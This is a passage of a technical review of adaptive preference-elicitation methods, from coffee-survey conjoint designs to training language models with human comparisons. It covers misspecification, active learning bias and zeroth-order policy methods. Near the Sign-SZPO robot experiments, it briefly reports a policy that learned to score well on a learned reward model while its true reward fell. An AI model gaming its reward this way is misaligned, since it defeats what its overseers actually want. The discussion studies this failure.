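Dropping $p(A)$ matters more when people differ. Suppose a café has one competitor and can add syrup and cinnamon to its coffee. Regular customers make up 60% of the market and already like the café's coffee much better than the competitor's. The other 40% have no strong preference. Everybody likes cinnamon, but only the regulars like syrup. The table gives each group's utilities relative to the competitor's coffee and the market shares that follow from the logistic curve.

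| Coffee | Regulars | Others | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 0 | 77% |
| Syrup | 4 | −1 | 70% |
| Cinnamon | 4 | 1 | 88% |
| Cinnamon and syrup | 5 | 0 | 80% |

Cinnamon alone has the largest market share. If the survey asks people to choose between coffee with cinnamon alone and coffee with both additions, 73% of the regulars and 27% of the others choose both. Overall, 55% choose both, so the average update makes syrup more likely.

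The correct weights would reverse this. A regular would almost always buy from this café with or without the syrup. Asked to compare each of the two coffees with the competitor's, a regular would give different answers only 2.4% of the time, compared with 50% for the other customers. Syrup therefore gains the café hardly any regulars and loses it many other customers. The Gradient-based Survey gives every respondent the same weight, so the regulars outweigh the people whose purchases depend on the syrup. From any starting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, its average update raises the probabilities of both syrup and cinnamon. It ends up recommending the coffee with an 80% share, and does so more reliably with more respondents.

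In general, the average change in $\phi_k$ is

$$\pi_k(1-\pi_k)\;\mathbb{E}\big[2P(\text{product with }k\,\succ\,\text{product without }k)-1\big],$$

where the average runs over the pairs that the survey is currently generating and $P$ is the share of the whole population. The updates therefore move toward products that win more choices against the survey's own current proposals. This is a kind of average win rate, but the set of rivals changes as the survey learns, somewhat as it does in Nash learning. If the pooled choices formed a cycle, the survey might never settle on one product.

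The survey also can't be maximizing market share in general for a simpler reason. In a mixed population, the best product can depend on the baseline, which here is the competitor's coffee. Yin and colleagues note that it doesn't, but that is true only for a single person or when everyone has the same utility. If the competitor's coffee improved by 5 for everyone, the regulars would become the customers who could plausibly choose either coffee. Coffee with both additions would then have a 30% share and coffee with cinnamon alone a 17% share. Because the survey never asks about the competitor's coffee, it would recommend the same product before and after this change, and the recommendation would be right in only one of the two cases.

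The updates also don't maximize average utility. In this example, the coffee with both additions happens to have the higher average, 3.0 compared with 2.8. But in the earlier example of the provocative response, most choices favored the response with the lower average utility, so the updates would favor that response too.

The simulations couldn't have revealed either problem. Yin and colleagues set out to maximize market share but scored the products by average utility. Except in the personalized version, the simulated tastes were spread symmetrically around their averages. When utility differences are symmetric, the product with the higher average utility always wins a majority of the pooled choices, so a method that follows majorities also finds the product with the highest average. Lopsided tastes would have been a harder test, because the majority can then choose the product with the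 lower average utility.

Even if everyone agrees, interactions can mislead the survey. Suppose plain tea has a utility of 1, tea with only lemon or only honey has 0, and tea with both has 2. If both probabilities start at the same value below one third, most of the informative questions compare plain tea with tea that has one addition. The average update then lowers both probabilities, and the survey settles on plain tea. If both start above one third, it moves toward tea with both additions. Because the survey assumes no utility formula, it can represent this interaction, but it may stop asking about the combination before the answers show how good it is. Every interaction in the simulations was negative, so they included no additions that are good only together.

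### Finding the best option and estimating values

Finding the best product and learning what people value can require different questions. *Adaptive Questionnaires for Direct Identification of Optimal Product Design* (Ren and Scott, 2017) shows that accurate estimates of preferences are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for finding the most profitable design. The paper divides the space of possible part-worths into regions, each with one best design. A rough estimate is enough to pick the right design when the true part-worths lie in a large region, but even a very good estimate can fall outside the correct region when that region is narrow.

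Ren and Scott simulated a survey about bathroom scales with 2,455 feasible designs. They compared a questionnaire whose questions were chosen to estimate the part-worths with one whose questions were chosen to separate the regions, running each 20 times with 100 questions per run. When the answers contained almost no errors, the second questionnaire identified the most profitable scale more reliably, while the first gave better estimates of the part-worths early on. In one difficult case, the best scale and its closest competitor differed only in price ($25 and $30), and a slight error in the part-worths was enough to confuse them.

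When the answers were very noisy, both questionnaires still estimated the part-worths well, but neither could identify the best scale. The financial loss was small because noisy choices also made the profits of different scales more alike. After enough questions, both questionnaires came close to the maximum profit. Missing the best option therefore does little harm when the chosen option is nearly as good.

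The same distinction appears among adaptive methods that assume no formula for utility. In *Gaussian Process Conjoint Analysis for Adaptive Marginal Effect Estimation*, Chen, Montgomery and Garnett model utility as an unknown smooth function with a probit link and compare rules for choosing the next question. In an example with one feature ranging from −2 to 2, a rule designed to find the most preferred option selects −2 next, where the effect of changing the feature on choices is already fairly certain. A rule designed to learn the utility function selects 0.88, where that effect is much less certain.

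The Gradient-based Survey is a method for finding the best option. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't estimate a choice model or rank all the possible products, and that explaining people's preferences would require additional tools. The values of $\phi$ can't serve as part-worths because they depend on the step size, the starting values and the number of questions. A larger $\phi$ for milk than for sugar therefore doesn't mean that people value milk more. As the survey converges, fewer and fewer of its questions cover the products it has ruled out, so if the winner is too expensive to make, the company may not know what to make instead.

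Yin and colleagues suggest including costs and prices in the objective so that the survey maximizes profit, but that would take more than the single comparison. Someone who would buy either of two products contributes more profit by buying the one with the higher margin, and a choice between the two doesn't reveal whether that person would buy from the company at all.

Political scientists know these limits from a method they often use, which also assumes no utility formula. It measures how much more often people choose profiles with a given feature, averaged over the profiles' other features. The average update in the Gradient-based Survey is based on a similar quantity. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, explain that such an average mixes how many people favor a feature with how strongly they feel about it, and depends on which profiles the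 researchers show. In data on choices between political candidates, the average effect of a candidate's gender was close to zero, although their model estimates that 83% of respondents prefer female candidates.

Acharya and colleagues bring back an additive utility formula and the logistic link to recover individual respondents' preferences and trade-offs. A neural network lets the part-worths vary freely with respondents' characteristics, but a profile's utility is still the sum of its part-worths, with no interactions unless the researcher adds them. They accept this restriction because quantities such as willingness to pay are defined in terms of a utility function. The Gradient-based Survey can do without the formula partly because it isn't designed to estimate such quantities.

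Choosing questions adaptively can't always make up for assuming less about how people choose. Susan, Golrezaei and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models*, assume nothing about utility except that each person has a fixed ranking of the options. They offer each customer one menu, observe the choice, and use the choices so far to pick the next customer's menu. They prove that even with unlimited customers and every possible menu, this method can fail to reveal how common each ranking is.

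Suppose that in one town, half of the customers rank four drinks in the order coffee, tea, juice, milk, and the other half in the order tea, coffee, milk, juice. In another town, half rank them coffee, tea, milk, juice, and half tea, coffee, juice, milk. Each drink gets the same share of choices in both towns from any menu that includes coffee or tea, and a menu of only juice and milk splits evenly in both. No series of single choices can therefore show whether coffee lovers prefer juice or milk. Susan and colleagues instead estimate something less detailed, the share of people whose favorite two, three or more options form a given set. These shares are enough to predict the choices from any menu.

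Susan and colleagues also discuss the trade-off between a model's flexibility and the data it needs. Yin and colleagues argue that their survey avoids this trade-off because it doesn't fit a choice model. In their simulations, the survey needed far less data than a neural network. But it needs less because it gives up information about most products, and it still requires an assumption about how different people's choices combine.

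A survey can estimate individual preferences without assuming a utility formula if its model shares information between similar products. In *Adaptive Preference Measurement with Unstructured Data*, Dew (2025) does this for clothing, using numerical summaries of the items instead of a list of features. Dew models each person's utility as an unknown smooth function of those numbers, and the survey asks about the items whose utility is most uncertain.

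Unlike Yin and colleagues, Dew tested the method on people. In one set of studies (Dew 2024, online appendix), respondents rated 40 items of clothing and then some new ones. Dew compared an adaptive version with a simple method that showed random items and predicted each new rating from the most similar item already rated. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.35 for the adaptive version and 0.17 for the simple method. When respondents instead said which of two items they preferred and how strongly, the adaptive version predicted the preferred item in 74% of new pairs, compared with 62% for the simple method. Both percentages are somewhat too high, because Dew counted any prediction as correct when the respondent was indifferent. The two methods differed in both the model and the choice of questions, so these studies don't show how much of the improvement came from asking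 adaptively.

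## How choosing questions adaptively can add error

The Gradient-based Survey assumes no utility formula and chooses its questions adaptively, but a method can have one of these properties without the other. A reward model trained on a fixed dataset assumes no utility formula but doesn't adapt. Most adaptive questionnaires in marketing assume that utility is a sum of part-worths.

Choosing questions adaptively reduces the number needed, but it can increase the error caused by a misspecified choice model. The scores a wrong model converges to depend on which comparisons are in the data, and an adaptive questionnaire uses that same model to choose the comparisons.

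### Cutting down the possible part-worths

Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, treat each answer as ruling out some part-worths. Suppose a better zoom and a longer battery life are each worth between $0 and $100 to a person buying a camera. The possible pairs of values fill a square, with the zoom's value on the horizontal axis and the battery's on the vertical. If the person chooses a camera with the better zoom over an equally expensive one with the longer battery life, the zoom must be worth more to them, so the computer discards the half of the square above the diagonal.

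The remaining triangle has corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (100, 100). A good next question is whether the person would pay $100 extra for both features together, because either answer rules out exactly half of the triangle. A yes leaves the points where the two values add up to at least $100, and a no leaves the rest. Asking about $190 would be nearly useless, since only 0.5% of the triangle is consistent with a yes.

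Toubia and colleagues call this preference for even splits choice balance. Their questions also cut across the longest axis of the region, where the uncertainty is greatest. In the triangle, the sum of the two values can be anywhere from $0 to $200 and their difference only from $0 to $100, so a question about the sum is better. With more features, the region becomes a many-sided solid, or polyhedron, and each answer removes part of it. The estimate is a point near the middle of what is left.

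In simulations by Toubia and colleagues, this method did well mainly when respondents answered accurately and differed a lot from one another. Accuracy matters because the method can't undo a wrong answer. Suppose the zoom is really worth $80 and the battery $40, but the person clicks on the wrong camera in the first question. The computer then discards the half of the square that contains the true values. If the person later indicates that the zoom is worth more than $70, only points where the battery is also worth more than $70 remain. Asking whether the battery is worth at least $50 would expose the mistake, but the method never includes that question because the answer is the same for every remaining point.

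Such mistakes are common. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice make the same decision about 75–85% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely each time, 80% consistency means that about 11% of answers are wrong. A person then has only a 15% chance of answering 16 questions without an error. The method also selects near-ties, which are the questions people are most likely to get wrong.

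*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) covers both curved utility functions of a single attribute and sums of part-worths, but it still assumes that neither the respondent nor the analyst makes errors.

### Letting later answers outweigh a mistake

Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, keep the two rules for picking questions but replace the hard cuts with a penalty. Let $w$ be the part-worths, and let $z_i$ be the difference in attributes between the chosen and the rejected option in question $i$. After $n$ questions, their estimate minimizes

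$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(1-z_i\cdot w)^2+\frac1n\,\|w\|^2 .$$

The sum pulls the part-worths toward values that give each chosen option a lead of 1. The last term keeps them small, so a few answers can't push the estimate to an extreme. A wrong answer now raises the loss of the true part-worths instead of ruling them out, and later answers can outweigh it. For the next question, the computer looks at pairs of options that the current estimate rates as equal and picks the pair that tests the direction in which the loss is flattest, where the answers so far constrain the estimate least.

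In a simulation with 500 respondents, polyhedral estimates stopped improving after a few questions, while the penalized estimates kept improving through all 16 questions. Further simulations varied how accurately respondents answered and how similar their tastes were. Hierarchical Bayes estimates of the part-worths were 11.9% more accurate with the penalized questionnaire than with the polyhedral one when respondents were error-prone, but only 2.9% more accurate when they weren't.

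Fixed questionnaires were harder to beat. Both adaptive questionnaires beat both fixed ones when respondents were accurate, but when respondents were error-prone, the penalized questionnaire beat both fixed ones in only three of six comparisons. Compared with the fixed questionnaires, it did worst when error-prone respondents also had similar tastes, since one good questionnaire then suits everyone.

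Abernethy and colleagues also ran an experiment with 500 members of an online panel, who chose among digital cameras described by five attributes. They assigned 125 people to each of four questionnaires: the polyhedral one, the penalized one and two fixed designs. Everyone answered 16 questions with four cameras each, then four random questions, and later ranked six cameras. The penalized questionnaire gave the best predictions in 8 of 12 comparisons and was never significantly worse than any of the others.

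The test is fair because its random questions don't favor the cameras that any of the questionnaires concentrated on. But all four questionnaires relied on the same additive utility formula, so the experiment supports adaptive questions under that formula and can't show how they perform when it is badly wrong. Abernethy and colleagues say their method could be extended to nonlinear utility, but they didn't test that extension.

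### Expected information gain

Bayesian adaptive design handles errors by working with probabilities from the start. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible set of parameters $\theta$ and updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule after every answer. The usual rule for choosing the next question $x$ is to maximize the expected information gain,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x,y)}{p(\theta)}\right],$$

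where $p(\theta)$ is the current probability of $\theta$ and $p(\theta\mid x,y)$ is its probability after the answer $y$. The average runs over the answers that the model predicts.

Suppose the analyst considers two theories about a respondent equally likely. If one theory predicts a 90% chance that the respondent picks the first option and the other predicts 10%, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information on average, out of a possible 1. If the predictions are 60% and 40%, it provides 0.03 bits. If both theories predict 50%, it provides none. The average prediction is 50% for all three questions, so choice balance alone can't distinguish them, and information gain is a better guide.

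However, the rule scores a question only by how well it distinguishes between the theories under consideration. If both theories are wrong, a question that would show this can have an information gain of zero.

### Gambles and the wrong theory of risk

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) study how adaptive questioning performs when the model is misspecified, in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. Active learning bias is the extra error that arises because adaptively chosen questions don't represent the cases one wants to predict.

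Suppose, for example, that the truth is $y=x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line. The most efficient way to estimate a straight line is to take half the measurements at each end. With plenty of data, the fitted line then runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and its average squared error over the whole range is six times that of a line fitted to evenly spread measurements. If the analyst had fitted a multiple of $x^2$ instead, measuring only at the ends would have done no harm.

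In linear regression with a known amount of noise, the answers don't affect which questions are best, so the analyst could plan them all in advance. The bias therefore comes from asking unrepresentative questions, which can happen whether the analyst chooses them adaptively or fixes them in advance using the wrong model.

Sloman and colleagues then simulated people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each of 200 gambles offered a gain $G$ with probability $p$ and a loss $L$ otherwise, and the alternative was no change. The fitted model was a simple version of expected utility theory, with one adjustable number $\alpha$:

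$$V=p\,G^{\alpha}-(1-p)\,L^{\alpha},\qquad P(\text{accept})=\sigma(V).$$

In some simulations the people followed this model. In others they followed a version of prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people distort probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains:

$$V=w(p)\,G^{\alpha}-\Lambda\,w(1-p)\,L^{\alpha},\qquad w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}},$$

with the loss aversion $\Lambda$ between 1 and 2. Each simulated person answered 100 questions, chosen either at random or by expected information gain. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each kind and measured how well the fitted model predicted choices on all 200 gambles.

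When people followed expected utility theory, adaptive and random questions both led to predictions close to the best possible, and the adaptive questions got there faster. When people followed prospect theory, the adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than the random ones. The bias tended to be larger when the model was further from the truth, though this relationship was weaker than in the researchers' regression experiments.

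Choosing questions by information gain does not protect against misspecification, as a gamble with even odds of winning or losing $10 shows. Under the fitted model, $V$ is zero whatever $\alpha$ is, so every version of the model predicts that a person will accept the gamble half the time. A person with $\alpha=0.5$, a loss aversion of 1.5 and no distortion of probabilities would accept it only 31% of the time. Repeating this question would soon prove the model wrong, but its expected information gain is zero, so the rule never selects it while any other question is informative. Random selection would choose it as often as any other gamble on the list.

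Sloman and colleagues reduced the harm by assuming noisier choices, making the fitted model ten times less sensitive to differences in value than the simulated people were. Their regression experiments suggest why this works. In those experiments, assuming ten times as much noise eliminated the bias. The improvement was nearly the same when they kept the questions from the low-noise design and changed only the noise in the fitted model, so the benefit came almost entirely from less confident predictions rather than better questions. The drawback is that the analyst learns less from each answer. In a further experiment, they fitted a straight-line logistic model to choices that followed a curve, and assuming more noise shrank the bias but never removed it.

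These simulations use a deliberately simple model, so they show that adaptive questions can do worse than random ones, but not how often this happens in practice. Sloman and colleagues note that earlier work didn't always find the bias.

### A chain of near-ties

Bradley–Terry scores can suffer from the same problem even when every option has its own free score. Suppose again that annotators answer at random 20% of the time. Option X has a utility of 4 relative to a base option, and comparing the two directly gives X a fitted score of 2.05, as before.

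Option Y has a utility of only 3, and the engineers never compare it with the base option. They compare the base with A (utility 1), then A with B (utility 2), then B with Y. Each step has a true gap of 1 and so a fitted gap of 0.776. The three fitted gaps add up to 2.33, so the model ranks Y above X.

The wrong link function compresses one large utility gap more than several small ones, and the choice of comparisons turns that difference into a wrong ranking. This happens even with unlimited data and a model that reproduces every choice share exactly. The comparisons form no loop, so the engineers can't check whether the odds around one multiply to 1. A more flexible utility function wouldn't help, because each score can already take any value.

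Designs that favor near-ties tend to produce such chains. Under the logistic model, the information that one comparison provides about a score gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the better option wins. This is 0.197 for a gap of 1 and 0.018 for a gap of 4, so comparing neighbors appears about 11 times as informative. The design therefore connects distant options mostly through the options between them. But nobody yet knows the neighbors of a new option like X. If the engineers first compare it with a standard reference, the data will contain one long direct comparison alongside chains of short ones.

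Near-ties aren't always harmful, though. If every comparison were between neighbors one unit apart, random answers would shrink every gap by the same 22%, and the engineers could correct this by raising $\beta$. Comparing distant options directly would distort the relative distances more. The error in the example comes from combining the two kinds of comparison.

The reversal also may not last. The fitted scores of X and Y differ by only 0.28, so a design that favors near-ties would probably compare them next, and X would win 68.5% of the time. If all five pairs were then equally common in the data, the fitted scores would be in the right order, with 2.46 for X and 1.85 for Y. The wrong ranking remains if the engineers run out of questions first, or if they collect comparisons in separate batches and never compare X with Y.

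When people disagree, average win rates also shift as an adaptive design changes the rivals that each option faces.

### Adapting without a utility formula

If the wrong formula causes the bias, it makes sense to choose questions adaptively without assuming a particular formula. Susan and colleagues go furthest in this direction, assuming only that customers have fixed rankings. They work out the rankings from the top down, asking each customer only once because an online shop can't count on the same person coming back.

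Suppose a shop sells coffee, tea, juice and milk, and wants to know how many customers rank coffee and tea as their top two, in either order, and juice third. The shop offers a menu of juice and milk, and 40% choose juice. That 40% includes the customers who like juice best (10%, from earlier menus) and those who rank it second, after coffee (5%) or after tea (7%). Subtracting these groups leaves 18%.

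Each calculation relies on earlier estimates that also came from subtraction, so small errors can grow exponentially from one level to the next. Susan and colleagues limit this by finding a much smaller set of quantities to subtract. They prove that the number of customers needed then grows only polynomially if the common rankings are random. When the set can't be kept small, their algorithm can ask more questions or report that its output may be unreliable, which a parametric model usually doesn't do. In tests on artificial rankings and on rankings inferred from a sushi survey, it recovered the common rankings better and with fewer questions than an earlier method that didn't choose its menus.

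This approach avoids the errors in the chain example. When each customer answers only once, a random answer looks the same as an answer from someone with an unusual ranking, so the model can represent the 20% who answer at random. It can also represent customers with different tastes, and it needs no link function. But it can't represent decoy effects, it treats every option as unrelated to the others, and its accuracy falls as unusual rankings become more common.

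Another approach is to specify only part of a utility model's form in advance. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) do this for prospect theory in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*. They keep the theory's rule for combining values and probabilities, but estimate the value function and the two probability-weighting functions as chains of short line segments. The rise over each segment acts as a part-worth, so polyhedral cuts work much as they do for cameras. The functions must still have the general shapes that prospect theory gives them. For example, the value function must flatten out for large gains and large losses.

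Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with the wrong theory, simulating a person who follows prospect theory but interpreting the answers as if the person followed expected utility theory. In tests with 10 to 50 questions, the true value function lay outside the set of remaining possibilities from 40 questions on. The answers contained no errors, so the wrong theory alone made the method rule out the true function. The resulting estimates of financial risk were too high. The test didn't include a version with random questions, so it doesn't show how much of the error came from choosing questions adaptively.

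Zhang and colleagues then compared their segmented functions with standard parametric ones that couldn't match the simulated person exactly. For probability weighting, the segmented estimate had the lower error from about 35 questions of each type on for losses and from about 40 on for gains. For the value function, it had the lower error at every number of questions tested. But they fitted the parametric functions to the segmented estimates instead of directly to the answers, which may have put the parametric functions at a disadvantage.

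Real answers would also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a person may have no clear preference between two gambles of nearly equal value, and that rounding the amounts can reverse the inequality that an answer adds. A method that looks for near-ties often has this problem, and each reversed inequality rules out the person's true preferences, just as a wrong click does.

Chen and Liu do allow for errors. They require the utility of money only to be increasing, concave and not too steep, but they assume that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes the link logistic. Their questions are random pairs of lotteries, and they estimate the amount of noise together with the utility function. In their simulations, the estimation error fell toward zero as the number of questions rose from 50 to 5,000, but it hardly changed when they instead fixed the noise at a tenth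 or ten times its true value.

Noise usually can't be separated from the scale of utility, but here it can because Chen and Liu set the utility of the largest prize to 1 and the utility of nothing to 0. A wrong noise level therefore makes the choice probabilities wrong. The simulated person's choices were extremely noisy, though, with a guaranteed $100,000 chosen over nothing only 52.5% of the time. The size of the effect may be quite different for real people.

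Chen and Liu say their estimates may lose efficiency if the errors aren't Gumbel. The random-answer example suggests a worse outcome, in which the estimates converge to the wrong gaps and more data doesn't correct them.

| Method | Assumption about utility | Adaptive questions | Errors in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | Sum of part-worths | Yes | Ignored when choosing questions |
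| Abernethy and colleagues | Sum of part-worths | Yes | Softened by a penalty |
| Zhang and colleagues | Free curves within prospect theory | Yes | None |
| Chen and Liu | Free curve within expected utility theory | No | Gumbel |
| Gradient-based Survey | No formula | Yes | Gumbel |
| Susan and colleagues | Any mixture of rankings | Yes | Treated as unusual rankings |

Most methods that drop the utility formula still make a strong assumption about errors, the one that fails in the chain example. Susan and colleagues avoid this assumption by not using utilities at all, so their method does not estimate distances between options.

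### Random questions, weights and checks

The simplest remedy is to choose some of the questions at random, as Sloman and colleagues recommend. The chain example, in which the engineers use four of the ten possible pairs among five options, shows how many random questions might be needed. If the engineers replace 10% of their comparisons with pairs drawn at random from all ten, X moves just ahead of Y. With 20%, X leads by about 0.2. Its true lead is 1, so correcting the distances takes far more random questions than correcting the order.

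Random questions don't guarantee good coverage if there are too few of them. Chen and Liu compared sets of lottery questions that could distinguish all the utility values in their model with sets that left some combinations untested. With 1,000 questions and 200 possible prizes, the error was 37% lower with the first kind of set, although the model was correctly specified in both cases.

Another remedy is to weight the answers. Suppose the engineers draw 20% of the questions at random from all ten pairs and divide the rest equally among the four pairs in the chain example. Each of those four pairs then has a 22% chance of coming up, and each of the other six has a 2% chance. Counting each answer about the six rarer pairs 11 times as much gives the same fit as if all ten pairs were equally common. That fit ranks the options correctly, since everyone shares one utility and one link.

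The weights make the estimates less precise, because a few answers get large weights. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 answers weighted this way give only about as much precision as 310 unweighted ones. Engineers who want scores that represent all pairs equally might therefore do better to draw the pairs at random from the start. Partial weighting gives more precision than full weighting but leaves some bias.

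Weighting also requires recording how likely each question was when the computer chose it, and deciding which comparisons the result should represent. It can't correct for questions that had no chance of being asked. A rule that always selects the question with the highest information gain gives every other question a probability of zero, so the engineers have to add some randomness to the rule before they collect the data.

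Finally, analysts can test the model as they go. Sloman and colleagues suggest using standard tests for misspecification and alternating between a flexible model and a simpler one. The analyst might estimate an unknown smooth function adaptively, then use its shape to revise the simpler model's formula before running another experiment. This takes more respondents but can produce parameters that are easy to interpret.

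Such tests work best on questions that the adaptive rule didn't choose. In the chain example, a test on the original four pairs would detect no error, because the model fits them perfectly. For X against Y, the model predicts that 43% will choose X, but 68.5% actually do. About 30 answers to that question would usually reveal the error.

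## What carries over to training language models

A coffee survey and a language-model training run both learn from people's choices between two options, but a language model's options are answers written one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. The Gradient-based Survey also handles more products than anyone could list, using only one adjustable probability for each feature. That approach is hard to apply to language models mainly because the effect of a token depends on all the tokens before it, and nobody can list the features of a good answer in advance.

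A company also needs only one product, while a language model has to answer prompts that nobody has written yet. In simulations, the Gradient-based Survey found the best of 1,024 products within 1,000 choices. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use 200,000 different training prompts in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* and ask for one choice on each. Running a separate survey for each of those prompts could take 200 million choices and would reveal nothing about a new prompt. Choices on one prompt help with another only if some model relates the two, so engineers have to assume something about how preferences carry over.

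Comparing texts also takes a lot of effort relative to generating them. Late in a product survey, people need to look only at the few features that differ. An annotator comparing two answers usually has to read both in full, whereas a model can easily write many candidates. In the online method of Asghari and colleagues, the model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the annotator sees two of them.

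Engineers also need a score they can apply to new answers, which the survey doesn't produce. In the same method, 64 choices update the reward model, which then ranks the sixteen candidates for each of the 64 prompts behind those choices and for 64 more that nobody has judged yet. The policy learns from 512 ordered pairs of answers for every 64 choices.

### Training a policy without a reward model

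An engineer who wanted to imitate the Gradient-based Survey would skip the score and adjust the policy directly after each comparison. *Sign-SZPO* does this for reinforcement learning in general. One round has four steps:

1. Draw a random number from a standard normal distribution for each of the policy's parameters $\theta$, and call the list of numbers $v$. Build a second policy with parameters $\theta+\delta v$, where $\delta$ is small.
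2. Run both policies and form $N$ pairs of outcomes, with one outcome from each policy. An outcome can be a single attempt at the task or a batch of $D$ attempts.
3. Ask which outcome in each pair is better, and take a majority vote.
4. Change the parameters to $\theta+\alpha v$ if the perturbed policy wins the vote, and to $\theta-\alpha v$ if it loses. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far they move.

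The update in the Gradient-based Survey has the same form. Random draws set its direction, and the answer sets its sign. In the survey, the draws determine which features the two products have, whereas here they change the policy itself.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and its average reward rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second. If $v=(0.5,-1)$, the perturbation changes the average reward by about $\delta(3\times0.5-1\times1)=0.5\delta$. The perturbed policy is better, so the parameters move along $v$, which lowers the second one even though raising it would increase reward. Over many rounds such errors cancel, and the average step points in the direction that raises reward fastest.

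The cancellation takes longer when there are more parameters. With $d$ parameters, the part of a typical step that points in the best direction is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ of the step's length. That is 1% for 6,000 parameters and 0.0009% for 8 billion.

*Sign-SZPO* assumes that one reward and one link function apply to every comparison. The link must be smooth and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero. It must also give even odds when the rewards are equal and treat the two options symmetrically. The annotators who answer at random 20% of the time meet all these conditions. *Sign-SZPO* only uses whether an option gets more or less than half of the answers, while Semiparametric Preference Optimization has to estimate the unknown link.

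The guarantee is about the slope of the average reward with respect to the parameters. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected slope at a randomly chosen round is at most

$$\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{F'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $H$ the number of steps in an attempt, and $F'(0)$ the slope of the link at zero. A small slope means that small changes to the policy no longer help much, so training may end at a policy that is only the best in its neighborhood. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many pairs per round.

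The last term contains $\varepsilon_D$, the difference in average reward below which comparisons of batches of $D$ attempts may favor the worse policy. Suppose the current policy's answers always have reward 10, while the perturbed policy's answers have reward 11 in 85% of cases and 0 otherwise. The perturbed policy's average reward is lower, at 9.35, but under the logistic link it wins 62% of comparisons between single answers, so a majority vote among enough annotators almost always picks it. If annotators instead compared large batches by their average reward, only 34% would choose the perturbed policy.

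Batches therefore provide information that single choices lack about how far apart the rewards are. That distance determines whether an 85% chance of a slightly better answer justifies a 15% chance of a worthless one. But $\varepsilon_D$ shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, and *Sign-SZPO* acknowledges that people may not be able to average over a large batch accurately. An annotator might have to read a hundred answers from each of two policies and judge which set is better on average.

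### Simulated robots and language models

The main experiments in *Sign-SZPO* trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with policies of about 6,000 parameters. Training lasted 1,000 rounds. In each round, 101 simulated judges compared a single pair of attempts. Their choices followed either the logistic curve or a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The other methods in the table assumed the logistic curve in both cases. One of them, ZPG, perturbs the policy in the same way but uses the assumed link to convert the judges' votes into a reward difference. These are the average rewards of the final policies over 50 runs:

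| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| *Sign-SZPO* | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

The comparison between *Sign-SZPO* and ZPG is the most informative, because they differ mainly in how they use the link. Under the linear link, ZPG lost 22% of its reward on one robot and 8% on the other, while *Sign-SZPO* lost 3% and 2%. According to the paper, the wrong link still gives ZPG the right direction but the wrong step size. Some of the loss may instead come from added noise in close comparisons, which the linear link also caused.

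The reward models' poor results are weak evidence about the effects of misspecification, because the models did just as badly when the link function was correct. The policy learned to score well on the learned reward while its true reward fell below its starting level. The reward model was trained only on attempts by an early policy and was about as small as the policy.

For language models, by contrast, the evidence favors using a reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried to update a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model without one, and their best attempt improved somewhat on ordinary RLHF but fell well short of their online method that used a reward model. That reward model started from a pretrained language model and kept learning from the current policy's answers. It also had the correct link function, since the simulated choices followed a Bradley–Terry model, so the test doesn't show whether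 a reward model would keep its advantage if the link function were wrong.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, train language models with ComPO, a method that perturbs only the output layer and asks no new questions. A perturbation counts as an improvement if it makes the preferred answer in an existing pair more likely and the rejected answer less likely. ComPO is meant for pairs whose answers the model gives similar probabilities, where DPO can backfire. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely, because DPO only widens the gap between the two answers in the pair. ComPO improved on existing direct methods across several families of models. But its yes-or-no signal about each perturbation comes from the model's own probabilities, so the experiments don't show whether people could train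 a language model by comparing perturbed versions of it.

### Exploring without trying to

If engineers keep the reward model and collect comparisons during training, they must decide which answers to compare. A standard approach in reinforcement learning is to favor options whose value is uncertain, because the learner may otherwise never discover a good option it initially underrated. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that RLHF does not need to favor uncertain options. In each round, their method draws one answer from the policy that looks best on current estimates and one from the base policy, collects a choice between them, and refits the model.

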